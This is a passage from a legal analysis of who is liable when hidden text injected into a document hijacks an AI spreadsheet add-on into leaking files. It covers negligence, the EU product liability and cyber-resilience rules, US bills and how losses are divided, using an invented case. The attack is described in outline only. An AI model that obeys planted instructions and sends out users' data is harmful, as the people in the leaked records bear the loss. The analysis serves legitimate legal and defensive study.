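To prove causation, the claimant must first show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. If hidden text would have fooled every model on the market, the claimant can't blame the leak on the developer's choice of model. But the claimant could still blame the developer for letting the model open every workbook, if a narrower permission would have kept the stolen files out of reach.

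A defendant will argue that the person who wrote the hidden text freely chose to steal, and that this choice broke the causal link between any carelessness by the defendant and the harm. American courts accept this argument when the crime was a surprise. They generally reject it when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless, a rule that the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, states in section 449. For example, a hotel that ignores a broken lock on a guest's door can't defend itself by blaming the burglar who came in through that door.

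Published warnings about prompt injection make the defence look weak for a developer or model provider. It would be stronger if the attacker had combined an injection with something no one had foreseen, such as a new flaw in the host's servers.

The lawsuits against Salesforce test the argument in a different setting, because the criminals in those cases deceived people. During 2025 thieves copied data from the Salesforce databases of companies including the insurers Allianz Life and Farmers, the fashion company Louis Vuitton, and TransUnion. In many attacks of this kind, a caller posing as technical support talked an employee into connecting a malicious application to the company's Salesforce account. These breaches differ from the thefts through Salesloft Drift, in which the attacker already had tokens stolen from the developer and did not need to fool a customer's staff. The Farmers breach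 happened in May 2025, more than two months before the Drift thefts began.

Malcolm Scott, one of the first claimants, sued over the breach at the insurer Farmers, which affected more than 1.1 million customers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Salesforce Sued Over Data Breach Affecting 1.1 Million or More* (2025), Scott called it a "hub-and-spoke" breach, with Salesforce as the hub and its clients as the spokes. On that description, Salesforce was the common source of the trouble at each client.

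The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, which decides whether to gather similar federal lawsuits before one judge, took a different view in its *Transfer Order and Order Denying Transfer* of 16 December 2025. Some claimants had asked it to gather 41 actions over the thefts from Salesforce customers, arguing that all of them raised questions about a vulnerability in the platform. The panel refused, finding that each breach was a social engineering attack on a Salesforce customer, "not an exploit of Salesforce itself with downstream consequences". Each case would depend on matters such as which employee the attackers had approached, how that employee had reacted, and what procedures the company had for such calls. Most of the complaints did not mention Salesforce. By then, even the claimants who had made the request wanted to withdraw it, because they had come to think that the attacks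 were distinct.

The panel did gather the 54 lawsuits against TransUnion, which all arose from one breach at one company, before a judge in Chicago. Some of the lawsuits also named Salesforce, and the panel left the judge to decide whether those claims belonged there.

Salesforce will quote the panel's finding that nobody had exploited its platform, but the panel was deciding only how to organise the lawsuits and held no trial of the facts. It did not consider whether Salesforce should have made it harder for an employee to connect an unknown application. The claimants can still try to prove that the attack, though aimed at a customer, succeeded partly because of a weakness in the platform's design.

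The 13 class actions that a judge in Salesforce's home district combined in January 2026 continued separately. They allege negligent data security, according to the Daily Journal. Salesforce moved to dismiss the combined complaint on 22 May. At that point, a hearing was set for 29 October 2026, according to the Northern District of California's docket for *In Re Salesforce Customers Security Incident Litigation*. It is unclear whether the judge has ruled since. A decision on whether a host owes a duty to the people in its customers' records would be directly relevant to a hijacked add-on.

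A claimant must also show that this leak caused their loss, rather than one of the many others that may have exposed the same details. In *Resnick v. AvMed* (2012), thieves stole two laptops from a health insurer, and criminals opened accounts in the names of two of its members 10 and 14 months later. The Eleventh Circuit still found the connection plausible, because the laptops held the kind of information the fraudsters had used and both members had been careful with their data. At trial, the insurer could have tried to prove that the information came from somewhere else.

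### When the only loss is financial

Under the *economic loss rule*, a person generally can't recover in negligence for a purely financial loss, meaning one that doesn't follow from an injury to their body or damage to their property. If a carelessly steered ship hits a bridge, the bridge's owner can claim the cost of repairs, but a café that loses customers while the bridge is closed usually gets nothing. Courts apply the rule because they want to avoid liability to an endless number of people and prefer businesses to divide financial risks in their contracts.

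California's Supreme Court applied the rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A leak from an underground gas storage facility had driven thousands of people out of a Los Angeles suburb, and local businesses lost much of their trade. The court held that the businesses could not recover those losses from the gas company because they had suffered no personal injury or property damage.

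The economic loss rule is awkward for victims of a data leak. They may have paid for credit monitoring, spent evenings on the phone to banks, and worried about what a thief might do. Only the money spent on credit monitoring is clearly a financial loss. Claimants often stress the lost time and anxiety to escape the rule, but a court may then find such harm too slight, or of the wrong kind, to support a negligence claim.

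In *Dittman*, Pennsylvania's court held that the rule applies to duties that come only from a contract, and that UPMC's duty to protect its employees' data existed independently of any contract. The 40,000 people would want their case heard in a state that follows this approach.

California allows an exception if the parties had a special relationship. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a contractor's delay in renovating an airport building cost a restaurant there some of its business. The restaurant had no contract with the contractor, but its claim survived. The court considered:

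- how far the work was meant to affect the restaurant
- how foreseeable the harm was
- how certain it was that the restaurant had suffered it
- how closely it was connected with the contractor's conduct
- how blameworthy that conduct was
- whether liability would help prevent future harm

The foreseeability and prevention factors favour the people whose records leaked. The hardest factor for them is whether the add-on was meant to affect them. A tool built to sort clinics' patient lists is obviously about patients. A general spreadsheet assistant is meant to save office workers time, so its developer could argue that it was not meant to affect the people whose details are in the files.

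The rule also limits the customer's claims against companies it has no contract with. The customer paid $600,000 to respond to the leak and might want to sue the model provider in negligence to avoid the developer's $18,000 cap. But its loss is purely financial, and a court may well say that it should have protected itself in its contracts. Massachusetts's highest court rejected a similar claim in *Cumis Insurance Society v. BJ's Wholesale Club* (2009), in which credit unions had paid to replace customers' cards after thieves stole card data from a retailer. Institutions do not always lose at the first stage, though, and Bloomberg Law reports that Snowflake largely failed to have financial institutions removed from the Montana litigation.

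### What these claims have been worth

A plaintiff can have standing to sue and still not recover damages. In *Krottner v. Starbucks* (2010), a thief had stolen a Starbucks laptop containing the details of about 97,000 of its employees. The Ninth Circuit held that the employees had standing because the theft had put them at real risk of harm. In a separate ruling the same day, it upheld the dismissal of their negligence claim because Washington law did not allow damages for a risk of future harm alone.

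Proving damage is even harder for a large group, because one person may have lost $5,000 to fraud and another nothing. The Accellion claimants got past the question of duty, and the court later certified classes for nominal damages only. Certification let some people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Nominal damages are a token sum that recognises a violation of someone's rights without compensating a measured loss, so the court doesn't have to work out what each person lost. At $1 each, the 40,000 people in the invented case would receive $40,000 between them instead of $2 million.

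Settlements are a better guide to what defendants pay. In the MOVEit litigation, Bank of America and the accounting firm Ernst & Young agreed to pay $2.5 million to a group of nearly 200,000 people, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bank of America, Ernst & Young Pay $2.5 Million in MOVEit Case* (2026). That is about $12.50 per person before legal fees. At the same rate, compensation for the leak in the invented case would be $500,000, a quarter of the assumed figure. Kroger, an American supermarket chain that had used Accellion's software, agreed in 2021 to pay $5 million for about 3.8 million people, or roughly $1.30 each.

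Individual victims' losses can differ greatly from the average. Bloomberg Law's *Nebraska Bank to Pay $2.4 Million to Settle MOVEit Breach Suit* (2026) describes a proposed settlement under which customers of Union Bank & Trust could claim up to $2,500 for ordinary losses and up to $10,000 for extraordinary ones, or take $100 instead. Such a settlement can work because most people never file a claim.

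All of these companies had used flawed software that somebody else wrote. They were the ones with a name the victims recognised and money to pay. Their settlements don't show that a court would have found them negligent, since a company may pay a few million dollars just to avoid years of legal fees.

### The four companies in the invented case

In the MOVEit and Accellion cases, flaws in a shared product exposed many organisations, whereas in the Salesforce cases, according to the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, the attackers tricked each organisation separately. This difference matters a great deal for an injection, which has elements of both. The attacker has to get a particular customer's add-on to read a hostile document, but the document works because of a design that every customer shares. The panel's questions about which employee was deceived, and how that person reacted,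 may have no answer when the text was invisible and only the model read it. An injection therefore seems closer to the MOVEit cases, at least if the same document would have worked on any customer's add-on.

The *customer* is the easiest of the four to connect with the affected people. It collected their data, as UPMC did, and chose to let an add-on open the files. If it gave an add-on installed to tidy up invoices access to 40,000 people's records, a jury could easily call that careless. If the add-on needed those records and the customer had followed the developer's security advice, it would have a respectable defence. Its small size may protect it more than the law does, because lawyers paid a share of the winnings have little interest in a defendant that can't pay.

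Affected people suing the developer would rely on Accellion to establish a duty. To prove the developer breached that duty, they would point to the design choices a European regulator would examine, such as broad permissions and outside scripts. The developer could point to the customer's choice of files, but in most states that would only reduce its share of the damages, not defeat the claim.

The *model provider* is probably the hardest to hold liable, because the affected people are two companies away from it. The length of the chain did not by itself protect the defendants in the MOVEit cases. But Progress had sold a product with a specific flaw it could fix, while a model provider can again argue that it supplied a general tool and published its limits. Evidence that the provider had recommended the model for this use would help the claimants.

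The *host* would first invoke Section 230 if the claim blamed it for listing the add-on. A claim about permissions would avoid that defense, but the claimants would have to show that the host owed them a duty, which is also at issue in the Salesforce litigation. Snowflake is the more favorable precedent for the claimants. They could argue that the host, like Snowflake, made a protection optional when it should have required it for everyone, such as approval before a formula contacts a new server. Their claim would be stronger if the host did not offer that protection at all, because customers could not have turned it on.

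### English law

The same people would probably not rely on negligence in England, where data protection law already gives them a right to compensation. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), a customer sued the owner of the electronics chain Currys PC World for £5,000 after hackers put malware on its systems. The High Court struck out the negligence claim. The judge saw no need for a separate duty of care alongside the statutory one, and held that distress short of a recognised psychiatric illness does not count as damage in negligence. English courts also restrict claims for purely financial loss and generally do not hold one person responsible for failing to stop another's crime.

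The judge in *Warren* also struck out claims for breach of confidence and misuse of private information. Both require the defendant to have done something with the information, and DSG had only failed to keep thieves out. An injection might be different, because the developer's own software sends the files to the attacker, and a claimant could argue that this is a use of the information rather than a failure to protect it. The developer would answer that, like DSG, it did not intend to disclose anything. No English court seems to have decided the point, which could matter to people who can't show a breach of data protection law.

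England also has no close equivalent of the American class action for such claims. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a consumer campaigner tried to sue Google on behalf of more than 4 million iPhone users it had allegedly tracked without permission, suggesting damages of £750 each. The Supreme Court blocked the claim because the data protection law then in force required each person to prove their own damage. If the same approach applies to the 40,000 people, and each has a claim worth about $50, proving a claim could easily cost more than it would bring in.

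## Is an add-on that obeys injected text a defective product?

A company can defeat a negligence claim by showing that it took reasonable care. Under product liability, the maker of a defective product has to pay for the harm the defect causes even if nobody at the company did anything wrong. Someone burned when a kettle handle snaps has to prove that the handle was defective and that the defect caused the burn, but doesn't have to show what went wrong at the factory. The usual justification is that a maker can spread the cost of rare accidents over all its buyers, which an injured person can't do.

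The EU has had a product liability law since 1985, but lawyers argued for years about whether software was a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles the question by covering software, including AI systems, whether the user installs it or reaches it over the internet. A free add-on counts if the developer supplies it in the course of business, but hobbyists' open-source software doesn't. Mere information isn't a product either, so the directive covers the add-on but not the document containing the hidden text.

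The people whose data leaks may still get no compensation, because the directive covers only certain kinds of harm and a leak alone isn't one of them.

### When the new rules start

The directive applies to products that companies place on the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, but the EU corrected the date in May 2026. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules. That would include at least the original version of ChatGPT for Google Sheets, which OpenAI launched in the spring.

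An update can bring an older add-on under the new rules if it substantially modifies the product. Unless product safety law sets its own test, an update counts as substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the nature of the hazard or makes it worse. Giving a spreadsheet assistant the power to send emails might qualify, but a routine bug fix would not.

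Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December, and many have been slow. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished with less than four months to go. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken only early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. Germany has since published its law, on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December.

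If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. The old national law still applies, although judges must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must also implement the directive. The rest of the UK keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the 1985 rules and may not cover software supplied without a physical object.

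### Who can claim, and for which losses

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and they don't need a contract with the maker. The 40,000 people in the invented case therefore qualify, but the company that installed the add-on can't use the directive to recover the $600,000 it spent on its response, even if the add-on was defective.

The directive covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the "destruction or corruption of data". A leak by itself causes none of these, because the thief gets a copy and the original stays intact. The directive's recitals, which guide courts in interpreting it, distinguish destroying data from leaking it and say that privacy infringements and purely financial losses should not "by themselves" trigger liability.

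| What the hijacked add-on does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Leaks a company's accounts | No, because a company can't claim |
| Leaks a person's address, causing worry but no illness | No |
| Leaks bank details that a thief uses to take money | Probably not, because the loss is purely financial |
| Deletes a company's workbooks | No |
| Deletes a family's only copy of its photographs | Yes, for any resulting loss that the law can value |
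| Leaks medical notes, causing a diagnosed mental illness | Probably, if the patient can prove the cause |

Under the directive, an injection that destroyed data, such as a family's photographs, could therefore lead to a claim, but one that only copied the data to a stranger could not. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) similarly says that a company selling an AI agent that acts for its users under the company's own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses.

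### Leaked accounts and leaked medical notes

Suppose an add-on follows hidden text and sends a manufacturer's accounts to an attacker, who sells them to a competitor. The competitor learns the manufacturer's margins, undercuts it and wins a contract worth $500,000 in profit. Even if the manufacturer can prove every step and the developer admits that the add-on was badly designed, the manufacturer receives nothing under the directive because it is a company. Its owner can't claim either, because the fall in the value of the business is a purely financial loss. The manufacturer has to rely on its contract with the developer, subject to any liability cap in it.

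Now suppose the customer is a clinic and the leaked workbooks contain psychotherapy notes. The attacker emails patients and threatens to publish what they told their therapists. A blackmailer did this without AI in 2020 to patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics. If 100 of the 40,000 people develop a diagnosed mental illness, and each spends $3,000 on treatment and loses $5,000 in earnings, their claims come to $800,000. They may also recover damages for their suffering if national law allows it. The other 39,900 are distressed but not ill, and have to claim under data protection law instead.

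The better reading seems to be that the directive covers the patients' illness even though a leak caused it, but no court has tested this. The directive includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health" in personal injury and doesn't restrict how a product may cause it. The developer would probably object that the directive excludes leaks, but the recitals only rule out liability for a privacy infringement by itself, and these patients are claiming for an illness.

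Causation would be harder to prove. A psychotherapy patient may well have been ill already, so the developer would ask for proof that the leak made the illness worse. The directive presumes a causal link if the harm is typical of the defect, but most people whose data leaks don't develop a mental illness. The blackmail emails would help the patients, because a doctor could compare a patient's condition before and after the threat arrived.

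### Is it a defect if every model can be fooled?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. The test is objective, so it doesn't depend on the developer's good intentions or one customer's unusual expectations. Courts must consider the product's design and instructions, its foreseeable use, and relevant cybersecurity requirements. According to the recitals, a cybersecurity weakness can make a product defective.

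The directive now counts mental illness as an injury, so an add-on sold to clinics can raise a question of safety even if it can't physically injure anyone. A developer might still deny that safety is at issue, and that may be a good answer if the add-on only handles sales forecasts.

The developer's more serious argument is that the public can't expect a level of resistance to injected text that no model has. People don't call an email program defective because one fraudulent message gets past its filter. The directive also says that a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists or appears later. OpenAI's removal of script generation from its add-on therefore wouldn't prove that the earlier version was defective, although a court could consider it as one factor.

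The patients would reply, as they could in a dispute about adequate security, that the model is only one part of the add-on. The public needn't accept an add-on that opens every workbook in the account when its model misreads a document, even if it has to accept that the model will sometimes make that mistake. Narrower permissions could have kept the attacker from getting most of the patients' notes.

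National courts applying the old rules have reasoned that the lack of a safer design is a defect, though the directive doesn't explicitly include this rule. In a 2009 case about side airbags that had inflated without a collision, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a carmaker must use the safety measures that are technically possible and reasonable, and that if a danger remains, it must weigh the danger against the product's benefits and warn users. An add-on developer could pass this test by showing that narrower permissions would have made its product useless, but that would be hard to show for a spreadsheet assistant.

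According to the directive's recitals, a maker can't make a defective product safe by warning users about everything that might go wrong. Adding the warning that PromptArmor found missing from OpenAI's documentation would therefore have helped OpenAI less than changing what the add-on could do. The developer would also struggle to argue that an employee misused the add-on by importing an outside data set, because foreseeable use includes ordinary carelessness.

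A model probably isn't defective merely because someone can fool it, but an add-on that lets a single misreading cause the loss of a whole account may well be. The argument for a defect is strongest if the interface offered a control that did not work, because a user who has switched off automatic edits has more reason to expect protection than one who never saw such a setting.

### Proving the defect

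The injured person has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its injection tests or its records of what the model read. If the developer fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Under the recitals, which mention AI specifically, claimants don't have to explain how the system works to benefit from this rule.

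The developer can rebut each presumption. National laws may also differ, since Reed Smith found that Finland and Sweden proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". It is unclear whether the directive allows such wording.

### The developer's defences

Under the best-known defence, the state-of-the-art defence, a maker isn't liable if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company itself knew. While the developer can still update the add-on, knowledge that emerges after launch also counts.

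This defence suits a drug with a side effect that no test could have revealed, but it doesn't cover a well-known danger that is hard to prevent, such as prompt injection. A developer might try it for a completely new attack route. It would fail in Finland, which will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith.

A maker can normally also escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. But this defence doesn't apply if the defect comes from software or missing security updates that are still within the maker's control. Most add-on developers can change their product at any time, so a developer that switched to a weaker model in March couldn't defend itself by showing that the January version had worked well.

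Under Article 13, the developer also can't reduce its liability by showing that someone else's act contributed to the harm, and the recitals give the example of an outsider exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The same rule applies if the clinic carelessly gave the add-on far more files than it needed, so the patients can still claim their full loss from the developer. A patient's own carelessness could reduce the claim, but a patient who has never heard of the add-on can hardly have misused it.

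Under Article 15, neither a contract nor national law can limit what a maker owes an injured person. An $18,000 cap in the developer's terms would therefore not reduce the patients' $800,000.

### The model provider and the host

The model provider can be liable as the maker of a component. A component includes a digital service that the product needs in order to work, so a model running on the provider's own servers can qualify. The injured person can then claim from the developer, the provider or both. (How those two divide the bill is a separate matter.)

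The model's provider is liable only if the model was defective and made the add-on defective. It can also avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the add-on's design. Suppose two add-ons use the same model. One can open only a single workbook and can't contact outside servers, while the other has no such limits. If the same hidden text hijacks the model in both but only the second add-on leaks data, the provider has good evidence that the design was to blame. Its defense would be much weaker if its model followed half of all planted instructions when comparable models followed one in twenty.

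The host is the maker of its own platform, and a patient could argue that a platform offering only account-wide permissions is itself defective. The host isn't automatically liable for the add-on too, because under the recitals a maker doesn't consent to another company's component merely by making the connection technically possible. But the host can be liable for the add-on if it presents it as part of its own service. In the recitals' example, a television is sold as including a video app that the buyer has to download from another company, and the television's maker is liable for the app too.

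The directive places lighter obligations on the host when it acts as a marketplace. An online store that lets consumers buy from traders can be liable if an average consumer would think that the store, or someone under its control, had supplied the product. Even then, the store can avoid liability by identifying a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request. This would be easy for an add-on from OpenAI but harder for the copy of the AITOPIA sidebar, whose publisher had hidden its identity.

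### The Cyber Resilience Act

While the directive compensates people after an injury, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 regulates the security of connected products in advance. It covers software that companies sell or supply in the EU, including browser extensions, along with any remote processing the software depends on. It generally doesn't cover services that run entirely in the cloud. There is some doubt about whether it covers spreadsheet add-ons, because users "install" them but most of the processing happens on the developer's and host's servers.

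The Act's duties start in stages, and since 11 September 2026 makers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of discovering the problem, even if they haven't yet told the customer, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. PromptArmor's demonstration would not have triggered this duty, because nobody had reported an attack on a real user.

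The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will have to:

- assess the security risks and release the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities
- use secure default settings, and process only the data the product needs
- limit the ways in which an attacker can get in, and the damage a successful attack can do
- give outsiders a contact address for reporting flaws, and deal with their reports
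- supply security updates, usually for at least five years

Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act applies directly in every member state, but governments still have to organise its enforcement. The Bundestag's *Ausschuss billigt Gesetzentwurf zu Cyberresilienz-Verordnung* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee approved Germany's enforcement bill in October.

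The Act may be most useful to an injured person as evidence. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts presume a product is defective if it violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered. From December 2027, a patient could point to needlessly broad default permissions or an unread mailbox for security reports as violations. The unread mailbox would help the patient's case only if someone had reported the flaw before the leak.

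Neither law gives ordinary victims of a leak a new right to compensation. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. A week later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that lawmakers were divided over bringing such rules back.

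### Software and AI as products in the United States

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and courts still disagree about whether software is a product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of tort law that courts use, defines a product as tangible personal property but includes other things if people distribute and use them in a similar way. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a tool for estimating whether a defendant would reoffend was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because it was neither a tangible item nor close to one.

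More recent rulings look at the feature blamed for the harm. In 2023 the federal judge handling lawsuits over teenagers' use of social media examined particular functions, such as parental controls, and refused to decide whether whole platforms were products. She let some of the claims proceed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product where her claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

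That distinction would help someone suing over a hijacked add-on, because the complaint is about permissions and scripts, not what the chatbot said. Many states also ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, so a plaintiff can argue more directly than in Europe that the add-on should have had narrower permissions.

The main obstacle is still the kind of harm, because strict product liability in the United States generally requires personal injury or damage to property other than the product itself. The economic loss rule therefore blocks most claims over leaked data. The clinic's patients might find it harder to get compensation than they would in Europe, because some states don't compensate mental illness without physical injury or symptoms.

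### The AI LEAD Act

A bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would settle whether AI is a product. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law when one causes harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill on 29 September 2025.

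PolicyRisk lists four grounds for suing a developer under the bill: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was dangerous when sold. Breaking a safety law would count as a defect. Claimants would have four years to sue, and the National Law Review notes that they could sue over harm that happened before the bill became law. Companies would probably challenge that retroactive reach as unfair. State law would still apply except where it conflicts with the bill, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

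The bill also covers "deployers", companies that put an AI system to use. They could be liable for misusing or modifying it without permission, but could ask the court to drop them from the case if the developer is available and solvent. The four companies involved could dispute which of them are developers and which are deployers. An add-on developer builds its AI system on another company's model, so the customer could see it as a developer while the model provider sees it as a deployer.

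The bill gained more sponsors in March 2026 but remains a proposal. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

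## Dividing the loss among several parties

Several companies can be liable for the same leak, each for a different reason. The customer may have given the add-on access to files it did not need, the developer may have requested permissions that were too broad, and the host may have offered no narrower ones. A court then has to decide how much an affected person can recover from any one of them, and the companies have to divide the loss among themselves afterwards. The choice of rule affects the outcome most when one of the companies cannot pay.

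Suppose all four companies in the invented case are liable for the $2 million in compensation, and a court divides responsibility like this:

| Party | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | 40% | $800,000 |
| Developer | 35% | $700,000 |
| Model provider | 15% | $300,000 |
| Host | 10% | $200,000 |

These shares are invented, like the rest of the case. A company that was not responsible pays nothing, and the others pay more. For example, if the host was not responsible, the customer's share rises from $800,000 to about $889,000.

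### Paying first and claiming back

Under Article 82(4) of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), if several controllers or processors involved in the same processing are responsible for the damage, each is liable for all of it. This *joint and several liability* lets the affected people claim full compensation from any one of them. Under Article 82(5), a company that has paid full compensation can claim back from the others the share that matches their responsibility.

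The affected people can therefore choose the defendant with the most money. Suppose they sue only the model provider. It must first pay the whole $2 million, and can then claim $800,000 from the customer, $700,000 from the developer and $200,000 from the host. If all three pay, the provider bears only its own $300,000 share, but it may have to win three more disputes to recover the other $1.7 million.

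Claimants still have to show that the provider is liable. A processor that met its own duties and followed its instructions is outside Article 82(4), however rich it is. The customer is often easier to sue because it is the controller. In a case that Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in November 2025, a user sued a music streaming service over data that had leaked from the service's former processor. The Bavarian State Commissioner for Data Protection (2026) lists the judgment as covering a controller's duties when it stops using a processor, and its possible liability if the processor keeps the data and hackers then take it. According to Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026), the court also repeated that merely losing control of personal data counts as damage.

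Article 82(5) refers to a company that has paid "full compensation", so if a company settles for half the claim, the others may refuse to contribute. The article also has no rule on who bears the share of a company that cannot pay.

### Contribution in the UK

In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the *Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978* lets a company that settles in good faith claim a contribution without proving that it was liable, as long as the facts alleged against it would have made it liable. Scotland has its own rule.

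The Act applies whatever the legal basis of each company's liability, so a customer liable under data protection law could claim a contribution from a developer liable in negligence. Both must be liable to the same people for the same damage. If the developer broke only its contract with the customer, it is not liable to the 40,000 people, so it owes no contribution. The customer would have to sue it for breach of contract instead.

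The court sets whatever contribution is "just and equitable", from nothing to the whole amount, based mainly on each party's responsibility for the damage. Litigation Letter's *Assessing contribution* reports that in *Brian Warwicker Partnership v HOK International*, the Court of Appeal held that factors that did not help cause the damage should carry only limited weight. The permissions a developer requested would therefore matter much more than how rudely it treated the customer after the leak.

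Under the Act, a liability cap agreed before the damage limits a company's contribution if it would also have limited what the injured person could recover. The affected people never agreed to the developer's $18,000 cap, so this rule doesn't limit the developer's contribution to their $2 million. The rule would apply if the customer were the injured party. If the host compensated the customer for its $600,000 in response costs and then claimed a contribution from the developer, the host could recover no more than $18,000. The Act also preserves indemnities and any contract term in which two companies expressly limit or exclude contribution between them.

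The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that the Ministry of Justice supports and a senior judge chairs, published its view of liability for AI harms on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the Taskforce expects companies to allocate liability for AI mainly by contract, with negligence applying where no contract does so. Depending on the facts, model developers, application developers and the companies that deploy AI tools could all be liable. If several were liable for the same damage, the 1978 Act would let them claim contributions from one another. The statement isn't law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

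### American states that limit each company to its own share

In the United States, the rule depends on the state. Massachusetts, where the MOVEit litigation is taking place, has kept joint and several liability. Defendants there split the damages equally among themselves, regardless of their degrees of fault. Each of the four companies would owe $500,000, so the host would pay as much as the customer.

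Other states, including Arizona, Florida and Georgia, generally use *several liability*, under which each defendant pays only its own percentage. The affected people have to sue all four companies to recover the full $2 million. If one company has no money, the affected people lose its share.

Georgia also lets a jury assign part of the fault to someone who isn't in court, even a criminal. The state's Supreme Court confirmed this in *Couch v. Red Roof Inns* (2012), where an unknown attacker had assaulted a motel guest. If a Georgia jury assigned half of the fault to whoever wrote the hidden text, the four companies would owe only $1 million between them, and the rest would probably go unpaid. Florida's Supreme Court, however, ruled in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997) that a careless business can't reduce its share by blaming the criminal it should have guarded against. Florida's rule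 seems better for an injection, since the companies' safeguards are meant to prevent that kind of attack.

Some states make a defendant pay the other defendants' shares only if it bears most of the blame. The threshold is more than 50% in Texas and at least 60% in Pennsylvania, with exceptions. None of the four companies reaches either figure, so each would pay only its own share. *Dittman* makes it easier to establish a duty in Pennsylvania, but the people whose data leaked may still have to collect from each of the four companies.

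### Recourse between makers of a defective product

The Product Liability Directive also imposes joint and several liability. Under Article 12 of the final text from the Council of the EU, an injured person can recover full compensation from any company liable under the directive. Article 14 lets that company seek contributions from the others, but leaves the details to national law.

Ireland's rule resembles the British one. Under the *Civil Liability Act, 1961* (Irish Statute Book, 1961), the court sets a just and equitable contribution according to each party's fault. But a company can't recover a contribution from someone it has to indemnify, so a developer that had promised to cover a host's losses from such claims could not ask the host for its $200,000.

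Under the directive, a company that builds a small firm's software into its own product can agree not to seek reimbursement from that firm. This would help a developer with 20 employees whose add-on the host sells as part of its platform. It wouldn't usually protect a model provider, which is rarely small, and the injured person can still sue the small firm directly.

The customer only used the product, so it isn't liable under the directive. The makers would therefore have to rely on national law to recover its $800,000.

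### When the developer cannot pay

Suppose the developer becomes insolvent before paying anything, and its creditors get nothing. Its $700,000 then falls on different people under each rule:

| Rule | Who bears the developer's $700,000 |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 82 | The company that paid the affected people, unless national law spreads the loss |
| UK contribution rules | The solvent companies, as the court thinks just |
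| Several liability in some US states | The affected people |
| Product Liability Directive | The solvent makers, with national law deciding how they share it |

Read literally, Article 82(5) leaves the loss with whoever paid first. If the customer paid first, it can recover $300,000 from the model provider and $200,000 from the host, so it bears $1.5 million. If the host paid first, it recovers $1.1 million and bears $900,000, or 45% of the compensation, although it was 10% responsible.

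A court could reach a fairer result by spreading the $700,000 among the solvent companies in proportion to their shares. The customer would then bear about $1,231,000, the model provider $462,000 and the host $308,000. German law generally does this between parties who owe the same debt, and the 1978 Act is flexible enough to allow it.

Under several liability, the three solvent companies pay $1.3 million and nothing more. Each affected person receives $32.50 instead of $50.

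The table's last row matters only for harm that the directive covers, such as a patient's diagnosed mental illness. The model provider and the host would have to cover the developer's share if their own products were also defective. If they weren't, the patients might have nobody to claim from under the directive. According to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, member states may set up compensation schemes for such people, but these should not use public money.

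Making solvent companies cover an insolvent one is reasonable because they chose to do business with the developer, or at least to let it onto their platform, and could have asked whether it had insurance. The affected people had no such choice. The host would object that it is paying mainly because it has money. Many American legislatures abandoned joint and several liability because of that objection, and it has some force for a company that was only slightly at fault. Spreading the loss among all the solvent companies partly answers the objection without making the victims bear the loss.

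### Who should bear the largest share?

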